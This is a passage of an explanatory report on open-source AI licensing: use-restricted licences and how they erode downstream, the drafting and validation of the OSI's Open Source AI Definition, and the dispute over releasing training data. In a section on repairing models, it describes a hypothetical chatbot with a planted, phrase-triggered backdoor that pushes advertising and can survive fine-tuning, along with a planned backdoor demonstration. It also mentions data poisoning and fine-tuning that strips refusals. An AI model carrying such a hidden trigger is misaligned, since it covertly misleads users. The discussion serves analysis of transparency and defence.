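By January 2024 only Apache 2.0, at 38 per cent, was more common than RAIL. These figures probably overstate how many developers chose restrictions, because anyone who published a modified Stable Diffusion was supposed to keep its licence. RAIL came fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

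McDuff and colleagues also compared seven licences with use restrictions and found 22 kinds of ban. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but fewer dealt with medical or military uses. The researchers supported the licences but worried that so many variations would confuse users. They interviewed four developers who had used such licences, and one said their team had neither the expertise nor the resources to write its own. The researchers proposed a tool that would let developers assemble a licence from standard clauses, as Creative Commons does for creative works.

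Meta's 2023 terms for Llama 2 combined similar bans with protection for its own business. The acceptable-use policy forbade activities that risk death or injury and required developers to tell users about any known dangers of their system. Meta also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, a condition with no obvious connection to safety. OpenRAIL licences leave out such commercial conditions. The OSI's criteria rule out both kinds of restriction, so a licence with only the safety terms would not be approved either.

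### Whether the restrictions held

Contractor and colleagues advise anyone who writes a use restriction to consider how they will detect a violation, what consequences it will have and how they will enforce the terms. A developer who has published weights lacks the oversight that a hosting company has, so a violation may never be discovered. If it is, the developer's main remedy is to sue, which requires money, an identifiable defendant and a court with jurisdiction over them. The outcome is harder to predict because it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights.

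The alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models illustrates this weakness. Meta had far more money for lawyers than most developers, but its ban apparently did not stop a foreign army. Özcan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should worry more about who can get the weights than about what the licence forbids. That is reasonable for states, which Stallman had predicted would ignore such terms, but the case does not show whether an ordinary company would ignore them too.

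Contractor and colleagues place more hope in deterrence. Many companies have lawyers who review the licence of every program they use, and might obey a restriction to avoid a lawsuit. Deterrence works only if the restriction stays visible as other people adapt the model and build products on it, and two large studies in 2025 suggest that it often disappears.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were derived from others. They compared the licences of the original and derived models in 320,065 pairs. The licence changed in 15 per cent of pairs (about 48,000), usually from more restrictive to more permissive. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models required anyone who passed on a modified version to include its terms, which banned uses such as sexual chatbots. When developers changed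 this licence, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than to obey the original licence. Carelessness could also explain much of the change. They found automatically generated documentation on about 30 per cent of adapted models, so some developers may never have thought about the licence. The 15 per cent figure covers all licences, including permissive ones, so it does not show how often people removed use restrictions. Some developers added restrictions by putting a RAIL licence on a model that had been under MIT.

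The losses look much larger when models become part of applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found about 136,000 GitHub projects that load popular Hugging Face models, and compared each model's licence with the project's. Only 0.4 per cent of the links from models with AI-specific licences, such as RAIL and Llama, led to a project with a licence of the same kind. They counted 35.5 per cent of all links as violations, and most of these were projects with permissive licences that used models with AI-specific ones.

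That headline figure depends heavily on how one interprets the licences. The researchers found a violation rate of only 3.2 per cent when they used the European Commission's table of compatible licences, and 1.1 per cent with a table from an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these rates are low because the tables were designed for ordinary software and do not account for use restrictions. But their own method may count too many violations. A programmer can put an MIT licence on their code without claiming that it covers the model, especially if the program downloads the model separately from Hugging Face. Programmers do the same when they connect to proprietary AI services. In the researchers' preliminary figures, 81.5 per cent of such programs had permissive licences, though these did not release anyone from the services' own terms.

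Both studies compare only licence labels, so they do not show whether anyone used the models in ways that the missing restrictions prohibited. A developer who removes a restriction without permission has probably not freed later users from it, but those users may never learn that it exists. A company lawyer who checks a program and finds only an MIT licence has no reason to warn the company, so the deterrent that Contractor and colleagues hoped for is lost where it was most likely to work.

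### The move to MIT and Apache

Several leading developers have since dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached a list of forbidden uses to its V3 model in December 2024 but released R1 under the MIT licence a month later. Alibaba chose Apache 2.0 for its Qwen3 models in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same that August for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI also asked users to obey the law in a short usage policy. Google kept its own terms for Gemma throughout 2025 and switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in 2026.

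These companies gave mostly practical reasons. DeepSeek emphasised that people could sell products based on R1 and use its answers to train other models. OpenAI advertised that businesses could build on gpt-oss without copyleft obligations or the risk of patent claims. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, sees such releases as a market strategy, driven by competition for leadership in AI. A familiar licence helps them compete because other companies' lawyers can approve it quickly. The same incentive would exist without criteria 5 and 6, although the OSI's list helped make MIT and Apache familiar.

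The leading companies have clearly moved away from use restrictions, but what people use may have changed less, or may even have shifted towards restricted models for a time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracked downloads from Hugging Face, reports that the share going to models with unrestricted licences had been falling, and that models with acceptable-use policies mostly took their place. Downloads include many older models, so they respond slowly to new releases.

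The protection lost when a developer makes this change depends on whom the restrictions might have stopped. A hostile state or a criminal gang would probably have ignored them. A company planning something legal but unwise, such as using a model for medical advice without supervision, might have taken notice if the terms were still attached to the model when its lawyers reviewed it. Nobody has compared the misuse of similar models under restrictive and permissive licences, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the evidence on enforcement and disappearing terms suggests that it is small.

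Changing a model's licence also leaves its other safeguards in place. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, the model will refuse them whether it is released under Apache 2.0 or a licence that bans weapons work. A user can fine-tune the model to remove those refusals whichever licence it has, and the ban would matter only if OpenAI found out and could take that user to court.

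## What does the Open Source AI Definition require, and how was it decided?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s definition of open-source software requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. When the OSI began to consider AI in 2022, nobody could say what the equivalent was for a model. The OSI's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* admits that the organisation did not even know what counted as the "program". The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), first released as version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, mostly sets out what a model's equivalent of source code is.

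The Open Source Initiative (OSI) decided that its definition would require a description of the training data, together with the code and the weights. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the idea that training data is equivalent to source code, even though a model learns its behaviour from that data. People wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, in code that others can read and rebuild into the same program, whereas a language model acquires its behaviour during training, often unpredictably, and even its creators have trouble repeating the process. The OSI also argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data.

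### What version 1.0 requires

A system qualifies if its terms grant the four freedoms and its developer supplies the preferred form for modifying it. For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative divides that form into three elements:

- Data information: a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, under OSI-approved terms.
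- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, under OSI-approved licences. It must show in full how the developer processed and filtered the data and trained the model.
- Parameters: the weights and other configuration settings, under OSI-approved terms.

The data information must include a complete description of all the training data, even data the developer cannot share. The developer must explain where the data came from, what it covers, how it was obtained and selected, and how it was labelled, processed and filtered. The developer must also list all publicly available training data and all training data that third parties can supply, including for a fee, and state where to get it.

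The code requirement goes beyond the software definition, which lets people build open-source programs with a proprietary compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a computer can run. The OSI says it treats the two differently because training code, unlike compilers, is not standardised.

The definition uses the word "terms" for parameters because it is unclear whether weights need a licence. The OSI still wants developers to state explicitly that the weights are free for everyone. The definition lists intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what the parameters "might include", so a developer can comply without releasing them. The research on how Olmo memorises and forgets information would not have been possible with a model that met only this minimum.

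The same rules apply to a developer who publishes only part of a system. Weights count as "open source weights" only if the data information and code behind them are available too.

The definition sets no test for whether two systems are "substantially equivalent", so this key phrase is hard to apply. One participant in the Open Source Initiative's September 2024 forum thread *We heard you* pointed out that a real check would mean training the model again, with all the computing power that takes.

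### Four classes of training data

The OSI accepted descriptions because it wanted open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids developers to share data. Its FAQ divides training data into four classes, and an open-source system may use any of them:

| Class | What it is | What the FAQ asks of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and reshare | Share it |
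| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it stays available | Disclose it, with details of where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that other people can acquire, possibly for a fee | Disclose it, with details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for explainable reasons, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

The OSI gives the example of a medical dataset that cannot be shared. A hospital could use a description of that dataset to build one with the same structure from its own patients' records.

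The FAQ says that developers must share open data, but version 1.0 of the definition requires only descriptions and lists. A developer who compiled a dataset entirely from openly licensed text could apparently comply by describing it and listing its sources, without publishing the dataset itself. Before the launch, one participant in the forum thread *The OSAID requires training data to be shared* asked whether the new draft required the data, and complained that the FAQ seemed to confirm a loophole instead of closing it.

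### A definition with a deadline

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) spent much of 2022 and 2023 on podcasts, panels and webinars with lawyers, researchers and companies. Early in 2023 it proposed a drafting process like the one used for version 3 of the GPL. The work would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. The OSI says its partners all worried that this was too slow, because "open source AI" might become a generic term with no clear meaning and EU regulators might write their own definition without the community. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024.

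The board also required the definition to have support from people who build, deploy and use AI, and from people affected by it. It wanted the definition to come with examples of existing systems that met it, which ruled out any standard so strict that no current model could pass.

The OSI hired a consultancy, Do Big Good, to run the drafting. In late 2023, participants at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms to AI. This was fairly straightforward, but the discussion then stalled over training data.

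To advance work on the definition, the OSI set up working groups in February 2024 to study four systems: the language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a collection of computer-vision software. The groups had 32 members from companies, universities, governments and non-profits. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, which made the model. Each group took a list of components from the Model Openness Framework and voted on whether each one was necessary to use, study, modify or share the system.

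The OSI added up the votes for each component. A component with at least twice the average total was "required", and one with between one and one and a half times the average was "maybe required". *Report on working group recommendations* lists the parameters, the model architecture and the code for training and running the model among the required components. Training datasets were only "maybe required", as were research papers and usage documentation. The OSI made everything in that category optional in its next draft, and acknowledged that it had drawn the line arbitrarily to see what would happen.

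### The miscounted votes

In September 2024, a month before the deadline, a forum participant called samj found that the OSI had miscounted the votes for requiring training datasets, recording 20 instead of 28. Only members of the Llama 2 group had been able to vote −1 as well as +1, and their negative votes had cancelled positive votes from the other groups.

OSI staff apologised in *We heard you*. They explained that they had removed the negative option after the Llama 2 group because it complicated voting, and agreed that each −1 should count as zero. The OSI later said the corrected count gave the same results. This seems right for training data. The 27 corrected totals that samj posted average just under 20, so training data's 28 votes are about 1.4 times the average, only just within the "maybe" range.

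Samj thought the corrected votes supported requiring the data, and argued that training data now had more votes than "training, validation and testing code", which the OSI did require. But samj's figures list further votes for training code under separate headings. Samj also used a statistical method to sort the totals into clusters. Training data fell on the "yes" side with two clusters, as did research papers and usage documentation, but in the middle with three.

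Some participants suspected that Meta had exploited the vote, and samj reported that one Meta employee had always voted against requiring data. But by samj's count, Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist who wanted training data to be compulsory, cast 49 of the 92 negative votes across all components. A confusing ballot explains his votes better than manipulation by Meta does.

An accurate count would not have settled the matter anyway. Zacchiroli wrote that the groups had split about evenly over data, and that voting was a bad way to decide complex technical questions. He thought the OSI had made a political decision, as it was entitled to, but should not claim the working groups had reached a consensus. The OSI replied that the process "was not supposed to be democratic". It said it had aimed to include a wide range of interests and had used the votes only to form a hypothesis.

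The OSI has since conceded that the fast pace sometimes hindered consensus, and that some companies did not have time to agree on an official position. It also left training data, the most disputed subject, until very late. Eighteen experts met in Paris to discuss it less than three weeks before the launch of version 1.0, and Open Future (2025) published the resulting white paper the following January.

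### Testing the draft on known models

The OSI hypothesized that its definition could make sharing training data optional and still include and exclude the right models. It wanted to include Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, even though Pythia's dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States. It wanted to exclude Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

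Volunteers reviewed 13 systems between May and July 2024, using successive drafts of the definition. Most could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. The OSI reported these results:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different licences or legal terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed, because of missing components, incompatible terms or both | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

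The results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. The OSI had chosen in advance which models to include and exclude, so the test mainly shows that the draft agreed with the OSI's existing judgement. Some of the reviews were not very independent. Three of Pythia's four reviewers worked at EleutherAI, and LLM360, the project behind Amber and CrystalCoder, certified itself. StarCoder2 appears in the results but not in the OSI's list of the 13 systems. The OSI describes the exercise as a learning moment and says the results are not certifications.

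The reviews also could not establish whether data information does what the definition says it should. *Initial Report on Definition Validation* states the exercise's assumption that descriptions of the data, together with the code, are enough for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system. Testing this would require someone to train a model from the documents, not just find them.

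The OSI noticed that developers who released their training and data-processing code also released their datasets. If this pattern continued, requiring the code might lead to the release of most of the data without a rule requiring that too. But the sample was small, and the developers had made their choices before the definition existed. A company that later wanted the open-source label could publish its code and withhold its data.

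The reviews were so difficult that the OSI decided to keep approving legal documents and not to certify individual AI systems. As a result, nobody at the OSI checks whether a developer who claims to meet the definition has described the data well enough.

The OSI's results do not specify which terms BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have to change. BLOOM's developers would have to drop the use restrictions meant to prevent harm, because the OSAID requires permission for any purpose. This may not be true of StarCoder2 and Falcon, since commercial conditions can also disqualify a licence. Use restrictions have survived poorly in practice, so BLOOM would probably lose little protection, but the OSAID would not require its developers to replace them.

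### Safety as "a separate conversation"

Version 1.0 does not mention safety. An earlier draft from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), version 0.0.7.1, had a paragraph headed "Out of scope issues", which said that the definition did not tell developers how to make a system "ethical, trustworthy or responsible" but did not stop them from doing so. The OSI later moved this statement to its FAQ, as a participant recalled in *Open-washing and unspoken assumptions of OSS*. The FAQ calls responsible development "a separate conversation" and recommends the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as a starting point.

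The FAQ also says that the definition puts up no barriers to responsible practice, which is only partly true. A developer who wants the label can test a model thoroughly, train it to refuse dangerous requests or decide not to release it, but they cannot forbid dangerous uses in the licence or require users to ask permission.

There are good reasons to leave safety out of the definition. It covers what people may do with a system and what materials they will get, and a system can be fully open but badly made. FOSSlife quotes a participant at an early OSI meeting who warned that openness "does not automatically mean ethical, right or just". In the thread *Training data access*, even a critic who wanted access to training data accepted that the definition was "orthogonal to ethics".

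The OSI would also struggle to judge safety. Most of its volunteers could not find enough documents to finish their reviews of openness, and assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes far more expertise. Other organisations can add their own conditions, as the Digital Public Goods Alliance does.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that the definition helps with safety indirectly. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), companies that build on a model need to know about its data to assess bias and safety risks and to check for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training material. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on companies making these checks, and the report gives no examples of any that have.

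The case for including safety conditions in the definition is that the OSI wanted lawmakers to use it. The OSI set an early deadline partly because EU lawmakers were about to give open-source AI special treatment, and it wanted them to use a definition the community had agreed on. Its 2025 report warns that an unclear definition could undermine safety. If a law asks less of developers whose models count as open source, a reckless developer can benefit as much as a careful one. Lawmakers could add safety conditions themselves, but they would first have to realise that the label includes none.

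In its first round of research, the OSI had asked what policies would protect people and society from harm, and a 2023 webinar had covered whether OpenRAIL licences should count as open source. The board had also insisted on involving people affected by AI, such as someone whose loan application a system had rejected. The final definition gives them a way to learn about a system's data, but does not require developers to look for harm.

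The lack of any rule about disclosing safety tests is harder to justify. A ban on weapons work would contradict the freedom to use a system for any purpose, but a duty to publish test results would not restrict anyone's use. The working groups classed evaluation results as "not required" and model cards as "likely not required". The OSI had asked them what people needed to use, study, modify or share a system, not what they needed to know before relying on it. The final text requires the code for validating and testing a model, but not the results.

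A rule requiring developers to publish safety test results could favour those who did not look for dangers, because they would have nothing to publish. To avoid that, the OSI would have had to require tests and decide which ones were good enough, and it did not have the staff or expertise to do this in 2024. It could still have asked developers to state whether they had tested the model for dangerous abilities and to publish any results.

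### Attempts to repeal or revise it

The definition's first supporters included Mozilla, Bloomberg, EleutherAI and LLM360, but none of the largest AI companies. The OSI said a committee would consider changes every quarter.

Some OSI members wanted to abolish the definition. FOSS Force (2025) reported that Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, a former OSI director, campaigned for its repeal in the 2025 board elections. The OSI excluded both of them and a third candidate from the final tally. Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) explained that two of the three had not signed the current board agreement and the other had returned it after the deadline. The OSI did not publish the votes for them, so the election doesn't show how many members wanted repeal.

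In September 2025, Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, argued in FOSS Force (2025) that the existing definition of open-source software was enough. She said that adding another had begun to undermine it, citing a Meta-sponsored report that made up its own definitions of both open-source AI and open-source software. The OSAID may have encouraged this, but Meta was already calling Llama open source before OSAID 1.0 came out.

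The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has discussed a new version since at least October 2025, when All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) advertised a talk on recommendations to the board for an update. In June 2026, the OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* introduced a two-year programme with Duke University. The programme will hold workshops to study the definition's effects and explore "potential updates or revisions". Google and Amazon Web Services are among the sponsors.

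The programme held its first "salon" in Raleigh on 21 October 2026 and scheduled another in Barcelona for six days later. The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) *Open Source AI Salon* invited a small group of experts from universities, industry, government and civil society. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) encourages participants to help shape the definition's future. By contrast, the OSI's *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026* (2026) emphasises research and "practical implementation", which suggests that the OSI is at least as interested in getting people to apply the current definition as in changing it.

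The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In 2024, anyone could look up how each member of a working group had voted. The change may help company employees who cannot speak officially for their employers, but outsiders will find it harder to see who influenced a revision.

Version 1.0 was still current in November 2026, and the OSI's announcements of the fellowship and the salons had set no date for a successor. Training data is the most likely subject of any revision. *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), by the developer-focused analyst firm RedMonk, calls data the sticking point in the original debate and sees no consensus even on which organisation should judge data licences. A revision is less likely to address safety, since none of the fellowship's announced workshop themes mentions it.

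## Must training data be released for a model to count as open?

The Open Source AI Definition lets a developer describe the training data instead of publishing it, and this is still its most disputed rule. Some critics want developers to publish the data so that others can inspect it and retrain the model. Others also want every item to carry a free licence, so that anyone may lawfully copy and change it. A developer who posts a large collection of scraped web pages has published the data, but the people who wrote those pages still hold the copyright, and many have not granted a free licence.

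### The case for treating data as the source

Training data mostly determines what a model does, much as source code determines what a program does, because the training code turns that data into weights. *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), from the think tank Open Future, accepts that data and source code do not correspond exactly, but argues that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy and that training data is the closest match. Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of the software company Lightning AI, complained in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) that the definition results in an open-source AI "whose source is not open".

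The Debian developer Russ Allbery made a fuller version of the argument in the Debian thread *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Allbery, 2025). He wrote that source code should let people audit a program and see how its makers built it, as well as change it. He conceded that weights are enough for some changes, but said they don't show how the developers chose or labelled their examples. He would require the training data even from a developer who had deleted it, because he thinks free software should give users more than equal footing with the original author.

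The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that people don't necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model. They usually start from the weights. Mark Collier of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, who helped draft the definition, says in All Things Open's *The Open Source AI definition* that his first instinct was to require the data. He changed his mind because source code gives a computer explicit instructions, while data influences a model only through patterns. He also contrasted the low cost of compiling a program with the cost of reproducing a leading model, which he put at more than $100 billion. That figure was far above the cost of any training run known in 2024, but his comparison holds at much lower costs.

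The OSI is right about how most people modify models. But Allbery's argument is mainly about studying them, and the freedom to study is one of the four freedoms the OSI promises. The OSI also claims that data information and code let outsiders build their own versions "using the same information as the original developers". This cannot be quite true if the developers have kept the dataset, because they can search it, correct it and train the next version on it, while outsiders have to assemble a substitute.

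The OSI also argues that a data requirement would confine open-source AI to a "niche" of systems trained only on open data. EU copyright law allows developers to train on some protected works but gives them no right to redistribute them. The rules also differ between countries, so a developer may be confident that it can legally use a collection at home but unable to assure people abroad that they can. The OSI gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, over which the Italian state claims rights. It adds that any large dataset will include some copyrighted material by accident, and that a model should not lose its open-source status when this is discovered.

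Open Future wanted a stronger commitment to open data, but it agrees that openly licensed material is too scarce and not varied enough to train large models well. Nearly all open projects therefore depend on text from the web. The supply of openly licensed material has since grown, and the OSI points to the Common Pile, a collection of such text from EleutherAI. But nobody has yet built a leading model from openly licensed material alone.

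Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the compromise in BigDATAwire by warning against a "gold standard" that no model builder would meet. Whether her warning is fair depends on which requirement she meant. Several developers whose models passed the OSI's trial reviews in 2024 had already published their datasets, so some models would still have qualified under a rule that required only publication. But a rule that required a free licence for every document in the data might have excluded almost every model.

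### A model trained on patient records

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans, then publishes the weights and code but keeps the scans private. Its patients may have agreed to let the hospital use their scans for medical AI, but not to let strangers download them. The model can still be open source under the OSI's definition, as long as the hospital describes the scans in enough detail.

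A second large hospital would benefit from this. It could assemble its own scans in the same format, run the published training code and compare the two models. But it could not check the first hospital's labels, so if a radiologist there had repeatedly mistaken one kind of tumour for another, the second hospital might notice odd results but be unable to find their cause. A clinic with too few patients to rebuild the model would have to adapt the weights, as it would with any open-weight model, although the description would help it judge whether its patients resembled those in the data.

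The Free Software Foundation says, in a statement quoted by FOSS Force, that a machine-learning application is free only if all its training data and related scripts are free too. It concedes that a developer may have valid moral reasons for withholding data, such as patients' privacy. The foundation would still call the medical model nonfree, but it thinks that using the model to diagnose disease could be excusable.

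Sam Hartman, another Debian developer, thinks a definition with this result is wrong. His example is a spam filter, which learns from real spam and real personal mail. Spammers own the copyright in their messages and have no reason to license them to the people trying to block them, so even a developer fully committed to software freedom could never satisfy a rule that required free data. When Hartman read Allbery's view that such a filter could not be free, he responded, "If that's true, then software freedom is wrong." In a reply to *Draft: Proposal Alternative*, Hartman (2025) objected that software freedom had sometimes meant giving up a convenient product but had never before ruled out a whole type of program.

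Allbery thinks a developer may fairly use other people's photographs to train a program to recognise cats, but he accepts that the result is proprietary if nobody can redistribute the labelled photographs, just as a program is proprietary if part of its source code is. For him, "free" describes what users receive, regardless of why they do not receive more. Hartman thinks "free" should be a standard that a well-intentioned developer can meet.

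The hospital example supports the OSI's claim that some valuable data has to stay private. It is weaker support for giving the model the same name as one whose data is public, because under a stricter definition the hospital could still publish the same files and call the result an open-weight model with documented data. The "niche" would have fewer models called open source but just as many available to download, unless a software archive, a funder or a law gave the hospital some benefit for using the label.

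### A fault learned in training

The data matters more to a developer who wants to repair a model. Suppose a chatbot recommends one company's painkillers whenever someone mentions a headache. Allbery expects companies to hide advertising in models this way, because they have an obvious financial motive. A developer with the weights could fine-tune the chatbot on better answers and test it again. This fits the OSI's account, since fine-tuning is cheap, does not need the original data, and is what most practitioners would try first.

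It is harder to know whether the repair has worked. If someone planted the behaviour so that only certain phrases trigger it, fine-tuning might remove it for the phrases the developer thought to test but not for others. Mo Zhou, who proposed Debian's rule on models, planned to demonstrate this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. He told Debian's voting list that he would plant a backdoor in a small neural network, then ask people who regarded weights as the preferred form for modification to remove it by editing the weights.

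With the data, the developer could look for the examples that taught the chatbot to advertise, delete them and retrain. Allbery thinks this is realistic at least for smaller models, and expects people to build tools for searching very large datasets. Few organisations could afford to retrain one of the largest models, but a developer who found the planted examples would still know which phrases to test and what the fine-tuning had to correct.

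A description of the data is a poor substitute for the data here. It might show that the training text included a certain health forum, but not which posts caused the trouble, and the forum may have since deleted them. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing hashes, short codes that identify the exact version of each file, but these help only people who can still find the files.

The OSI's own FAQ supports the critics on this point. Its answer on how to fix a buggy AI system lists the training and data-processing code, the weights and "all legally shareable data used in the training process". The OSI evidently thinks that data helps with repairs, although its definition does not require developers to release it.

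### What the stricter organisations want

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects, has published the most demanding standard, but only as an ideal and only for programming assistants. According to its *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), an ideal assistant would have fully identified training data that anyone could download under a free licence. It would also tell users when it had reproduced part of that data and which licence applied.

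In the committee's ideal, people would use the assistant only to write free software, a condition that is hard to reconcile with the four freedoms. A licence with that condition would fail the OSI's rule against restricting fields of use. The committee avoids the contradiction by calling its statement neither prescriptive nor definitional.

Bradley Kühn (also spelled Kuhn) of the Conservancy, who later campaigned to repeal the OSI's definition, regards public, freely licensed training data as the ideal. But in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024), he writes that he does not yet know whether anything less could respect users' rights. He expects the best minds to need at least a decade to work out where the line is. His main complaint is that the OSI drew one after two years and called it a definition when it could have published "recommendations". He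 also predicts that the OSI will find it almost impossible to tighten the rule later, because that would take the label away from systems that had earned it.

The Free Software Foundation has been firmer about the principle but slow to work out the details. It announced in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) that training data should respect the four freedoms and that a working group would develop full criteria. Kooyman and Siewicz presented *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* at a conference a few months later. They said that they were not machine-learning experts, had no deadline, and were still asking whether anyone could morally justify using an application whose training data was unavailable.

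The Free Software Foundation repeated this demand in 2026. In March, after learning that Anthropic's training data apparently included a book to which the foundation holds a copyright, it called on the company to share "complete training inputs" with every user, along with the model, as Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reports. In April, it criticised licences that forbid harmful uses of AI. According to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it complained that these licences did not require what users need to control their computing: the training inputs and settings, the trained model, and the source code for training, testing and running it.

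### Debian's unfinished vote

Debian came closest to turning the strict view into a working rule. On 21 April 2025, it opened discussion of a proposal, seconded by eight developers, to keep freely licensed models out of its main archive if they came without their original training data or program. The proposal left open whether such models could enter the section for nonfree software. An appendix on Debian's website acknowledged that some of the excluded models might meet the OSI's definition, so Debian and the OSI could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

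Other developers drafted alternatives. Mahinovs (2025), in *Draft: Proposal Alternative*, proposed treating the OSI's data information as the real source code and the training data as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a computer creates while building a program. Debian would then not have to store or distribute the data. If a model was too expensive to rebuild, its developer would also have to provide a way to modify it directly.

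The main test in Hartman's alternative was whether people could modify the model in practice. He thought even the OSI's requirement might be too strict, since Debian does not normally treat badly documented build instructions as a reason to call a program nonfree. At the other extreme, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models (v2)* (2025) would have excluded a model even from Debian's nonfree section unless its developer had obtained every training work legally and complied with that work's licence.

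Zhou withdrew his proposal on 8 May 2025 because there was too little time to prepare and he had realised that nobody knew which existing Debian packages contained models and might have to be removed. He sketched a program to search the archive for them. In *Withdrawing my option*, Hartman (2025) withdrew his alternative the same day to make an accidental vote less likely, although it did not yet have enough supporters. *Re: withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) quotes the constitutional rules, under which a resolution lapses once its supporters have withdrawn every option.

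The developer behind the strict counter-proposal resubmitted it in February 2026, in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). But the resolution Debian voted on that August was about how its own contributors may use language models. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* reports that the developers chose "Responsible Use of Generative AI", an option that permits such use and holds contributors accountable for the results. Debian has still not decided whether a model without its training data can enter the main archive.

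### Classes, licences and new labels

Several organisations have tried to avoid a yes-or-no answer on data. The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation now publishes, sorts its 17 components into three cumulative classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the model's architecture, final weights and basic documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I, "Open Science", also requires the training data and a research paper. Every class requires open licences for its components, so publishing more files does not make up for a restrictive licence.

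Choosing those licences can be complicated. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, recommends OSI-approved licences for code, open-data licences for datasets and weights, and Creative Commons licences for documents. The foundation wrote OpenMDW so that one licence could cover them all. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (Linux Foundation, 2025) explains that ordinary software licences were not designed for the mixture of materials in a model, and that many of the licences companies wrote for weights excluded certain users or uses.

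OpenMDW grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law to whatever the developer chooses to publish. It does not require the developer to publish any particular component, so developers can use the same licence for a weights-only release and a complete one. The Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve the licence in August 2026, but approval would not show whether a model's training data had been released. The foundation's Michael Dolan defended this approach to TechTarget, arguing that developers often cannot share their data and that a strict rule would in effect forbid open distribution.

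Anyone who sues claiming that a model released under OpenMDW infringes their patent or copyright loses their rights under the licence. This bears on the data dispute because a programmer who sued a developer for training a model on her code without permission could lose the right to use that model. According to TechTarget, some open-source licences have similar clauses, but these typically cover only patents. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the Linux company Red Hat, told the site that some people may think the extension to copyright goes too far. In a message that Dolan quotes from the review, Fontana also urged the OSI not to adopt a looser standard for "AI licenses".

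Fontana's own minimum for open-source AI is that the weights and any published software must have open-source licences. He acknowledges strong arguments that training data is the equivalent of source code, but does not think the community agrees on requiring it. The G7 digital ministers gave models that meet roughly this minimum a separate name in their 2026 vision for AI openness. Their scheme looks at five things: weights, the code for running the model, training code, training data and use restrictions. RedMonk, the analyst firm, lists four resulting tiers:

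- Open Source AI with Open Data, the most complete;
- Open Source AI, which allows some exceptions for data;
- Open Weights AI, with weights under an open-source licence;
- Weights Available AI, with weights under a more restrictive licence.

The OSI helped the ministers with this text, and the criteria for Open Source AI mostly follow its definition. The one stricter criterion, according to the OSI, is that a developer may withhold training data only where publishing it is legally or technically impossible. The hospital could still qualify under this rule, but a company that could lawfully publish its dataset and chose to keep it from competitors would not. Under the OSI's own definition, a full description of that company's data might be enough.

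The Digital Public Goods Alliance requires a project to be open, do no harm and contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Its harm rules cover the privacy and security of personal data, illegal or inappropriate content, and the protection of users from harassment. Developers must apply and supply evidence. The alliance would check the patient-records model for privacy problems, which the OSI does not do. It could also reject a model with completely open data because of what the model generates. The rules barely cover a model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons, so the alliance's approval does not mean a model is safe in general either.

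### One threshold or several degrees

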